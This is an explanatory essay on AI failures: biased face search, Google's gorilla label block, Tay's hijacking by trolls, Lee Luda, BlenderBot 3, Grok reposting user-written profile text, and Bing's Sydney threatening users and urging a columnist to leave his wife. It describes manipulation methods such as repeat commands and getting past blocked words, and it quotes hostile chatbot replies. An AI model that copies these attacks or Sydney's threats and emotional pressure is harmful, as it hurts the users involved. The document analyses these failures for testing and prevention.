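Britain's National Physical Laboratory recently tested the face-search software that police use to compare pictures of suspects with some 19 million custody photos. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain groups in its results.

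At a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This rate is how often the system returns a match for someone who is not in the database being searched. In 10,000 such searches for each group, that comes to 4, 400 and 550 false matches. The 99% figure does not include these errors because it covers only searches for people who are in the database.

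The police had some choice over these errors. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. They presumably thought it worse to miss a suspect than to get a wrong face that an officer could reject. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every potential match. The department has since bought a different algorithm which, according to a second Home Office summary, is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant variation between demographic groups. If that holds up in use, an operator could reduce the gap by choosing another product and adjusting it properly.

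### The missing gorillas

Google's patch stayed in place and expanded to more search terms. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". A spokesperson confirmed that Google blocked all four terms. Searches for "baboon", "orangutan" and "capuchin" still worked, but "capuchin monkey" did not. Searches for "zoo" or "jungle" returned some of the missing apes.

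Apple seems to have done something similar. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reports that an iPhone owner who had pictures of gorillas searched his photos for "gorilla" and got no results.

The New York Times compared four companies' apps in 2023, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos now also failed to find baboons and orangutans, so the block had apparently widened since 2018. Apple Photos also missed most primates, although it found a roll of Gorilla Tape by reading its text. Both apps could find lemurs. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, and Amazon Photos returned a range of primates when searched for gorillas. Google's spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

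By then Google's software could probably recognise a gorilla. When the reporters showed one to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a picture, it did not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, also suspected that Google and Apple could now tell primates from humans and were afraid for their reputations. But the Lens result does not show that the software could reliably tell them apart. A system can recognise every gorilla it sees and still occasionally mistake a person for one, which is the error Google fears.

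No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2023 test, so it is uncertain whether the block on primates is still in place. Google Photos has since gained Ask Photos, a search feature that runs on Google's Gemini model. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, mentions complaints that it struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, but users say Ask Photos also fails to find text in their photos, so it may just be a poor search tool.

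Google still seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that a user got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even with Ask Photos switched off. Searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures, much as "capuchin" had worked in 2018 when "monkey" did not.

### Dogs, guns and primates

In 2025 a photographer searched an iPhone for "dog" to find pictures of his wife's late pet, and the results included a portrait of his late grandmother, who was born in Ghana. He writes in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) that he had made the portrait black and white and brought out her dark skin against a white shirt, and he thinks this caused the error. Apple's app got only this one picture of her wrong, but it gave him no way to correct the mistake.

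Blocking primate labels could not have prevented this, and Apple could not easily block "dog", which must be one of the most popular searches in any photo app. Labels other than primates can also offend, since "dog" is an insult too. Zunger had mentioned the same confusion ten years earlier.

Another Google tool mislabelled a photo in April 2020, when people around the world were having their temperature checked for Covid-19. The research group AlgorithmWatch gave Google's Vision service a photo of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and the service labelled it "gun". When the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay, the label changed to "monocular". The "gun" label was gone within three days. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports Google's explanation that the service had mistaken objects for firearms across a range of skin tones. Google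 apologised and adjusted the confidence scores for firearms, a change broadly similar to the 99.99% rule above.

The overlay is good evidence that colour changed the label on that photo, but it does not show how often this happened. Agathe Balayn, a researcher on bias who tried several other images, thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. Only a test with many hands of each colour could settle whether it was biased. If the bias was in the data, better accuracy might not have helped. Google conceded in AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that an accurate model may learn or even amplify existing prejudices.

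Metz describes how that can happen with the example of Clarifai, a start-up that was training a pornography filter in 2017. The company took its pornographic images from pornographic sites and its harmless ones from stock-photo companies, whose photos showed mostly white people, so the system was learning to treat Black people as a sign of pornography. Raji, who worked there, noticed the skew in the data, which her colleagues had missed.

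In 2021 Facebook apologised and switched off a feature after people who had watched a video of Black men saw an automated prompt asking whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". A former Google employee told The New York Times that the software in the company's Nest security camera misidentified some Black people as animals during internal tests, and that Google fixed this before the product went on sale.

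### Should the label stay blocked?

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label, "at least for a while". She argues that people seldom need to label a gorilla, whereas a single mistake can spread a harmful stereotype around the world. The block means that somebody looking for zoo pictures has to scroll a bit further or search for "zoo". Without it, a few Black users would sooner or later find photos of themselves labelled as gorillas, as Alciné did. The case for the block is stronger still because the small inconvenience is shared by everybody, while the insult would fall on one group.

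Ordóñez objects that if companies block such errors instead of solving them, nobody can know whether to trust the same technology elsewhere. Google says it has worked with experts and used more diverse images. It may well have greatly improved the classifier, but the block prevents users from seeing whether it has. Alciné was dismayed in 2023 to learn that Google had still not fully solved the problem, and said he would never have faith in this kind of AI.

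Fixing the system has risks too. In 2019 Google tried to collect more scans of dark-skinned faces for a phone feature, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google's later attempt to correct for bias in Gemini's generated images also went wrong.

On balance, Mitchell is right about the label. One more such error would probably do more harm than the missing category does, and a better classifier would make the error rarer but not impossible. Google's silence about the underlying classifier is harder to defend. The company could keep the block and publish how often its software mistakes people for animals, broken down by skin tone, without showing anyone an offensive label.

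Other operators can't drop the label that causes the errors. Raji told AlgorithmWatch that some American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use software to detect weapons. This software has to report guns, so its operators have to make sure that it doesn't label a thermometer as a gun when a dark-skinned person is holding it.

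## Hostile users: Microsoft's Tay and later chatbots

Alciné came across the fault in Google Photos just by using the app, but the people who made Microsoft's chatbot Tay notorious were trying to make it misbehave.

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay in March 2016 as an experiment in conversation. The company built it to sound like a 19-year-old American girl and hoped to attract Americans aged 18 to 24. Users could write to it on Twitter or on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Anybody could read Tay's replies on Twitter, and no employee approved them first, according to Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016).

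### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Most accounts say that Tay lasted about 16 hours and posted some 96,000 tweets, and both figures hold up. *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from Nigeria's TechCabal, puts the first tweet at 1:14 p.m. but gives no time zone. Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's ID number, and the ID of Tay's first tweet gives 12:14 GMT on Wednesday 23 March, which is 1:14 p.m. in Lagos and 8:14 a.m. in New York. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off just after midnight with a tweet about humans needing sleep. That is presumably New York time, because Wired, based in San Francisco, has Tay going offline in the evening. Tay would then have been active for about 16 hours.

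The Verge found more than 96,000 tweets on Tay's account the next morning, or about 100 a minute. eWeek, a technology magazine, gives the same figure for the tweets left after Microsoft had begun deleting the worst ones, so the true total was probably a little higher. Nobody has published how many were offensive. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) calls the share troubling, but people mostly kept screenshots of the worst examples.

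According to The Daily Dot, the first complaints were about Tay's pick-up lines, and users then noticed that it seemed unprepared for subjects such as abortion and racism. A few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to the account on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and urged others to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay was soon tweeting that feminists should burn in hell, that Hitler was right and that George W. Bush was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft deleted many of these tweets, along with the timestamps that would show exactly how quickly Tay's output got worse.

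Microsoft staff seem to have intervened before Tay was taken offline. Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020) cites Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post, who noticed that Tay gave almost identical replies in favour of gender equality whenever people mentioned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video games industry. The replies looked as if an employee had written them. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reports that Microsoft also blocked some of the users who had provoked Tay.

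Tay briefly came back a week later, at about 8 a.m. GMT on 30 March, and tweeted a boast about smoking cannabis in front of the police. The Guardian's *Microsoft's racist chatbot returns with drug-smoking Twitter meltdown* (2016) describes how it then repeatedly sent its more than 210,000 followers the message "You are too fast, please take a rest". This was probably a stock reply for people who wrote too quickly. The tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so the bot may have been replying to itself, with each reply triggering the next.

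Microsoft made the account private and explained that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, says instead that Microsoft released a patched version and the same behaviour returned. This seems to be wrong, because Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, wrote that same morning that Tay was not posting racism or misogyny this time. The second episode was a mistake by staff, so it is weak evidence of whether Microsoft had fixed the original problem.

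### Where the words came from

Microsoft declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written Tay's algorithm, and it never published the technical details. Outsiders have had to guess how Tay worked from screenshots and the company's advertising.

The best-documented cause of Tay's offensive tweets is copying. Tay would repeat whatever users told it to, and The Verge found that many of the nastiest tweets came about this way. It is less clear why Tay could do this. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine Reason, blames badly conceived programming, and IEEE Spectrum also says that Microsoft built the function in. But Wikipedia, relying on the technology site Ars Technica, says the public doesn't know whether the ability was a built-in feature or something Tay had picked up from examples. A built-in feature seems more likely, because repeating is the sort of game that a bot meant to amuse teenagers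 might play.

The popular story is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. Microsoft had encouraged this idea by promising on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and a developer told BuzzFeed much the same on launch day. But both statements were about tailoring replies to the person Tay was talking to. Tay could have done this by remembering that user's earlier messages, without one user's abuse affecting what it wrote to others. Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made an online assistant, told Wired that Tay probably kept adding new conversations to its stock of material, but this was an informed guess, as he had not worked on Tay.

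According to IEEE Spectrum, Tay absorbed some of the trolls' language and later used it unprompted. In its example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The user had not told Tay to repeat anything, and The Verge describes the rest of the conversation as unremarkable.

Copying on command can't explain this reply, but Tay did not necessarily learn it from trolls. Microsoft had trained Tay on public data and on lines written by comedians, and people were arguing about Hitler and atheism online long before Tay existed. The company said it had cleaned and filtered the data but did not say what it had removed. The same doubt applies to an exchange in New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it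 was made up.

It would be good evidence of learning if Tay started using a phrase only after trolls had sent it, and then used it with people who had not mentioned it. Microsoft's logs might contain such a case, but a screenshot of a single reply can't show one. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, a user wrote that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon tweeted this as a fact. Tay may have learned the claim, or it may only have reworded a message it had just received.

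Tay's contradictions also make the popular version less convincing. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. It called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, a hero and a beautiful woman, but also wrote that Jenner was not a real woman. If Tay had been steadily adopting the trolls' opinions, it should have become more consistently hateful. These tweets look more like the output of a program that picked whatever words seemed to fit the latest message. Bishop lists Tay among the chatbots that relied partly on large databases of ready-made replies, which would be consistent with this explanation. However, a bot that was learning from friendly and hostile users at once might also have contradicted itself.

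How much Microsoft could have done depends on the cause of the abuse. The company could easily have removed a repeat command, and it could have held back new conversations until someone had checked them. The replies Tay composed itself were harder to control, because nobody can list every offensive combination of harmless words. If most of the abuse was copied, Tay is rather weak evidence that developers can't control what their systems learn.

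### What Microsoft had tested

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had put in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions to make talking to it "a positive experience". According to Lee, some users then made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this attack, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

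Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* assumes that it was Tay's repetition of users' words. This is plausible, since Lee's mention of a single vulnerability and a specific attack suggests one trick rather than a general tendency. But Tay gave its answer about Ricky Gervais without being attacked, so Lee's post, even if accurate, explains only some of the tweets.

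Ars Technica found independent evidence that Tay had filters. The chatbot gave safe, prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014, but had none ready when someone asked about the Holocaust. Microsoft had evidently thought about race and policing. Perhaps its staff prepared only for the awkward subjects that a well-meaning young American might raise, and so did not consider Holocaust denial.

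Testers who want a product to work can miss a fault even when they see it. One of Microsoft's volunteers may well have told Tay to repeat that pizza is great, watched it do so and reported that the feature was fun. A hostile tester would have tried a racial slur next. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, wrote in a tweet quoted by IEEE Spectrum that designers have to ask "how could this be used to hurt someone".

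Hostile users can also make a rare fault common. Suppose that ordinary users run into a fault once in every million messages. A trial with 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a trial with 96,000 messages has about a 9% chance. Now suppose that one person looks for the fault, finds it and describes it on a message board. If 1,000 people then use it five times each, it will appear in 5,000 of Tay's 96,000 tweets, or about 5%. This makes the fault some 50,000 times more common, even though the software hasn't changed.

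More testing with friendly messages would not have helped much. Ten times as many messages would raise the chance of finding this fault from 1% to about 10%. A few employees told to try to embarrass the company might find it in an afternoon, which is the reason for red teaming.

Twitter gave people an extra motive to attack Tay. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* points out that a public platform offers hostile users a public reward. Someone who gets a chatbot to praise Hitler in a private chat is the only person who sees the reply, but Tay's replies appeared on a verified account where anyone could see and share them.

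Scott and Yampolskiy's classification of Tay as an accident that no one could reasonably have foreseen is therefore hard to defend. The journalist Leigh Alexander, whom Bishop quotes, asked why nobody at Microsoft had known what would happen, given that women who worked online were talking about such abuse all the time. Microsoft's own filters show that it expected some trouble. The researchers Neff and Nagy fairly attribute Tay's collapse to the interplay between the bot and its users, but Microsoft chose where to release Tay and what strangers could make it do, so "negligent" seems a better label than "accident".

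The remedies were fairly ordinary. In Ingram (2016), *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, an expert suggested blocking certain terms and having people moderate the posts by hand for the first few days. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds a tweet, about nine people working at once could have read every tweet before it was posted, though busy hours would have required more. Microsoft could have afforded to pay them, or it could have made Tay tweet less.

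Lee argued that the company could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and that it would have to test with larger groups step by step, often in public. This argument is reasonable for replies that nobody could have anticipated, but it is a poor excuse for a command that let any stranger dictate a tweet.

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor to Tay called Zo, which refused to discuss subjects such as politics and religion. If a user kept pressing, Zo left the conversation. Like Google's block on the label "gorilla", this was a patch, and it also blocked polite conversations about religion. Zo stayed online until 2019.

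### Why XiaoIce gave no warning

Before Tay, Microsoft had what looked like strong evidence that such a bot was safe. It had launched a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in May 2014, and Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it. Microsoft reworked XiaoIce to make Tay.

That number is uncertain because sources report XiaoIce's use differently. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on the social network Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them. Ars Technica wrote of 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, while Bishop reports more than 10 billion conversations by August 2015. By any of these counts, XiaoIce had a far longer record than any test Microsoft could have run on Tay.

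A statistical rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the risk, based on such a record. If something has not gone wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that it goes wrong less often than 3 times in *n*. For 40 million conversations, that is less than once in 13 million. At that rate, counting every tweet as a conversation, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have had less than a 1% chance of causing a major incident.

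The rule works only if the new conversations are like the old ones, and Tay's were very different from XiaoIce's. Many people wrote to XiaoIce when they were lonely. The New York Times, as quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, reported that they turned to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it that they loved it. Someone confiding in a chatbot about a break-up has little reason to make it deny the Holocaust. Chinese platforms were also heavily censored, so showing off an offensive reply could be risky. Even millions of such conversations are hardly any guide to how a bot will respond to an organised attack.

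A BBC report in the AI Incident Database attributes the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce to Western audiences, who supposedly react very differently to a chatbot they can influence. That may be part of it, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of nationality because other things differed too. Tay was new, it answered strangers in public, and 4chan users had noticed it. An American bot that talked to lonely people in private might have caused as little trouble as XiaoIce.

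XiaoIce may also have had better protection. Its designers wrote that they had carefully cleaned its databases and used a handwritten reply to avoid offensive answers. Bishop quotes this from a 2018 paper, so some of the precautions may have been adopted in response to Tay. XiaoIce still got into trouble in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent removed it from the messaging service QQ for giving unpatriotic answers. One of these, about wanting to go to America, would not have caused a scandal on American Twitter.

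Engineers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Microsoft knew that the setting had changed. According to Lee, XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a radically different culture. XiaoIce's popularity was reasonable evidence about whether people would enjoy Tay, but poor evidence about how people who preferred causing trouble would treat it.

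### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

Later chatbots show that hostile users are only part of the problem. In December 2020 the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It attracted around 750,000 users in about three weeks. Some swapped tips on how to get sexual talk out of it, and got round the words Scatter Lab had blocked. But Luda also gave hateful answers to plain questions. When asked about lesbians, for example, it said that it hated them. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

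The source of Luda's words is known because South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Scatter Lab and fined it for misusing personal data. The company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from users of its dating-advice apps, and Luda chose its replies from about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written. Luda's prejudiced replies could therefore have come straight from its database, without any troll teaching it. Tay may also have drawn on a store of other people's sentences, which is a reason to be careful about blaming its users, especially since companies have an obvious interest in blaming users for a chatbot's offensive replies.

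Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to deal with hostile users in advance when it released BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. Users had to confirm that they were adults, accept that the bot might be offensive and promise not to provoke it on purpose. Within days the bot had told people that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. The promise probably kept few trolls away, but it showed that Meta expected such answers.

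Meta soon reported that users had flagged 0.11% of BlenderBot's messages as inappropriate. That rate, roughly one message in 900, may be tolerable for a research demonstration, but a bot as busy as Tay would post about 106 offensive tweets in 16 hours, enough to cause a scandal. The figure may also be too low, since people who provoke a chatbot for fun have little reason to report the result.

### Grok and the text in users' profiles

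In August 2026, ten years after Tay, users of the social network X found that they could write offensive text in their own profiles, ask the chatbot Grok to repeat it, and have Grok post it under its own name. The posts falsely accused Elon Musk of a sexual crime and called for his assassination. X quickly removed them and banned some of the accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, but neither xAI nor Musk issued a formal statement.

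The "glitch" in that headline is Grok's explanation, which it gave when users asked what had happened. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can give a plausible but wrong account of its behaviour, as Claude did when it described carrying the one. "Prompt injection" is also a loose label here, because it usually means hiding instructions in material that a chatbot reads, so that it follows them as if its user or operator had given them. From the description, these users openly asked Grok to copy some words, and it did. The mistake was to treat text that anybody could write as safe to publish.

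The similarity to Tay casts doubt on a common explanation of Tay's failure. Bishop cites the view that Tay failed because it could not understand what its words meant and had no idea who Hitler was. Grok can explain at length who Hitler was and why a call for murder is wrong, but it still posted such a call on request. A better grasp of language evidently doesn't settle whose words a chatbot should repeat in public, so the operator has to decide that and then train or filter the system accordingly.

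Copying is also one of the easier faults to limit. xAI could run a filter over each finished post, which would work whether the words came from a profile, a user's message or the model itself. The filter would wrongly block some posts, because people have good reasons to ask a chatbot to quote a threat they have received or translate an insult. But Grok could still meet such requests in a private chat, where the reply would not be published under its name.

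## Use outside the tested range: Bing's chatbot Sydney

Nearly seven years after Tay, Microsoft had trouble with another chatbot, this time mostly without an organised attack. On 7 February 2023 it added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released. Users had to join a waiting list, but people in over 169 countries tried it in the first week, according to Microsoft's blog post of 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*. Sources told The Verge that Microsoft had moved the announcement forward by a couple of weeks to counter Google's chatbot, Bard.

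### Threats and declarations of love

Some of the trouble started with ordinary questions. One user asked when the new Avatar film was showing in Blackpool. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot gave the current date as 12 February 2023 and the film's release date as 16 December 2022, which it said was still in the future. It then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. In the argument that followed, it suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote "You have not been a good user".

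Other people got threats and insults. The chatbot sent Marvin von Hagen, who had posted its confidential instructions on Twitter, the message "My rules are more important than not harming you", according to a tweet quoted in the newsletter Stratechery. Prakash (2023) reports in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" when another user turned out to be a journalist. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

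Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published the fullest record, a transcript of his two-hour conversation with the chatbot on 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admits to pushing it in order to test its limits. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own. It answered that it was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be alive. When Roose asked for its most extreme fantasies, it began a list that included making a deadly virus, and a filter then replaced the message with a standard refusal.

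About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose. It kept professing its love for much of the next hour and urged him to leave his wife. The filter didn't stop these messages, presumably because nobody at Microsoft had thought to block declarations of love.

### How a conversation can drift

Microsoft published an explanation on 15 February, the day before Roose's column appeared. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that did not fit the intended tone. The company thought that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions.

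This makes sense given how the chatbot produced replies. Its only memory of the conversation was the text that the software gave it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company's account of its safety work, explains that the software sent the model each new message from the user, along with Microsoft's instructions, the recent conversation and the top search results. The model then wrote a likely continuation, which the software included as part of the conversation the next time.

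In the Avatar case, the first mistake may have come from old training data, since the model's knowledge ended in 2021, according to the leaked instructions. Once the chatbot had written that the film was not out yet, that claim was part of the text it had to continue. When the user objected, the text began to look like an argument. People online often defend false claims they have made, so the chatbot was likely to continue by defending its own. Each defence made the text look more like a quarrel, which made an insult more likely.

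Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, described a related problem to the software developer Simon Willison, who quotes him in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). Parakhin said that users who wrote rude or strange things for several turns could "confuse the model about who said what". The model would then predict the user's next line instead of replying to the user, so a rude user would get rude responses.

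Roose's transcript fits this account fairly well. McGregor's (2023) commentary on it, *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner offers and builds on it. Roose had asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible" and praised it for being honest and vulnerable. His column says the declaration of love came "out of nowhere", but shortly before it he had told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. In an improvised scene, a declaration of love would be a fairly predictable response.

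The chatbot also seems to have copied its own earlier replies. More than ten of its replies, including one about programming languages, end by asking whether Roose believes it, trusts it and likes it. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, perhaps because the search results had added a lot of ordinary text about rakes to the conversation. Soon afterwards it was writing about love again, with all its earlier declarations still in the conversation.

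Drift is only a plausible explanation. Microsoft wrote that it "believed" these were the causes, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. The effect of a conversation's length is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject. Roose first mentioned the shadow self in his fifteenth message, so the replies became strange when the conversation was getting long and he was starting to ask for strange replies. The Avatar quarrel grew out of a simple question about showtimes, so a long session can't be necessary for things to go wrong.

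Drift also doesn't explain why Sydney went so far. ChatGPT, too, continued a text that included its own earlier replies, yet it had been public since November 2022 without a comparable scandal. Differences in training or instructions probably mattered too. Microsoft could have tested whether drift contributed by replacing the hostile replies in the conversations with polite ones and checking whether the next reply was still hostile. It didn't mention such a test in its posts.

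### Five questions at a time

The chatbot launched with no limit on conversation length. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and users to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* says that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

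Such a cap can work well because it limits how many replies can follow an odd one in the same conversation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being odd until the first odd reply, and a one in two chance after that. A conversation of 30 questions will then contain 0.245 odd replies on average. If the user asks the same 30 questions in six separate conversations of five, the average total is only 0.06, about three quarters less. The chance of getting at least one odd reply is about the same in both cases.

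The cap would have ended Roose's conversation long before he brought up Jung, but it would also have interrupted somebody planning a complicated holiday. Microsoft also added filters that cut off conversations about the chatbot's opinions or feelings. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, quotes the new stock answer to such questions, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Both measures were patches, because the model would presumably still have drifted without them.

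In a change closer to a repair, Microsoft began to label the text it sent to the model, to help it distinguish the user's words and the search results from its own replies. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took the increase to 8 turns as a sign that the labels were working. The cap later rose to 10 turns and then to 15, with 150 turns a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. But Microsoft was also revising the chatbot's instructions, so the higher limits don't show which change helped.

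### A search tool used for company

XiaoIce had been a poor guide to Tay because of distribution shift. With Bing, both the subject and the length of the conversations differed from those in testing. Microsoft intended the chatbot to find and summarise search results, help people refine their searches, and write things such as poems and letters. In *Building the New Bing*, Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, describes a staff argument over whether the product should look like a search page or a chat. One side cited searches for a particular website, and the other cited research sessions about shopping or travel. Neither example involved a lonely or bored person who wanted to talk.

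In its first-week post, Microsoft wrote that some people had turned to the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision". Scott told Roose that the vast majority of conversations in testing had been shorter and more focused than his. Microsoft could learn a lot from such tests about how the chatbot would plan a trip to Mexico City, but very little about how it would respond after an hour of questions about its feelings.

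Long conversations create another problem for testers. After 30 turns, much of the text the model has to continue is its own earlier output. A fixed list of test questions can't include this text, because it didn't exist before the conversation began. Testers have to hold the whole conversation or have a program do it.

Microsoft's surprise that some people used Sydney for entertainment is hard to accept entirely. The company had run XiaoIce, a chatbot that many people wrote to because they were lonely, and in the leaked instructions it told Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging".

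In the same week, 71% of users' ratings of the AI answers were positive. The chatbot could still have had a serious fault in long conversations, because few conversations were long. Microsoft told Prakash that 90% had fewer than 15 messages. If a tenth of the ratings came from longer conversations, all of them negative, 79% approval in the short ones would still give 71% overall. Some people may also have given a strange reply a thumbs-up because it was funny. Positive ratings later hid a fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o too.

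### "Impossible to discover in the lab"

Scott told Roose that it was good to have such conversations in the open, because "these are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab". He had a point. It would have been very hard to predict that the chatbot would tell Roose he had had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, tried to reproduce the strange conversations that others had posted, and found that the same prompts never seemed to work. Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks of real use than from several months in the lab.

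However, testers didn't need to predict that to discover that the chatbot could become hostile or clingy in a long personal conversation. Roose discovered it in one evening by typing questions. Microsoft says that experts spent many rounds trying to make the chatbot misbehave before the preview. It also describes an automated test in which a program played the user and GPT-4 checked the conversations for harmful content. Microsoft does not give the length of those conversations, but a program can easily send 50 messages in one conversation.

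Microsoft may have seen at least part of the problem in its own tests, although Scott called it impossible to find in the lab. *Microsoft's shoddy Bing AI chatbot has been in the making* reports that the new model sometimes gave very rude answers in-house, much like those of an older version of Sydney.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft had a public warning about the chatbot on its own support forum eleven weeks before the launch. On 23 November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained that a chatbot called "Sidney" had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. According to the replies Gupta posted, the chatbot wrote "You are irrelevant and doomed", and when Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that no one would listen. A support agent replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing, Semafor reports. Another user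 wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine. But a forger would have had to guess the chatbot's code name and a style of abuse that became widely known only in February. Willison notes that the post appeared a week before ChatGPT was launched. The forum has since closed, but an archived copy of the thread survives. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. This provocation makes the complaint a better warning, because the exchange fits the pattern Parakhin later described.

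Parakhin, however, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints. Willison guesses that the thread was so incomprehensible that nobody passed it on to the relevant teams, and the support agent's confusion makes this plausible.

Scott's claim is therefore true only of details such as the exact words the chatbot would write to Roose. Testers could have found its hostility by quarrelling with it at length, and Parakhin told Willison that his team had "missed" this kind of attack at first. Gupta did find it. More lab testing would not have helped Gupta's complaint reach the right people, but telling support agents to forward every report of an abusive chatbot might have. One complaint in a year of use would hardly have justified cancelling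 the launch, but testers could have learned from it what to try and spent an afternoon arguing with the new version about robots.

Microsoft's best defence is that the Indian complaint concerned a different model. Its spokesperson said that the chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020 was based on "earlier models". If Gupta was using one of those, the complaint was weaker evidence about the version launched in February.

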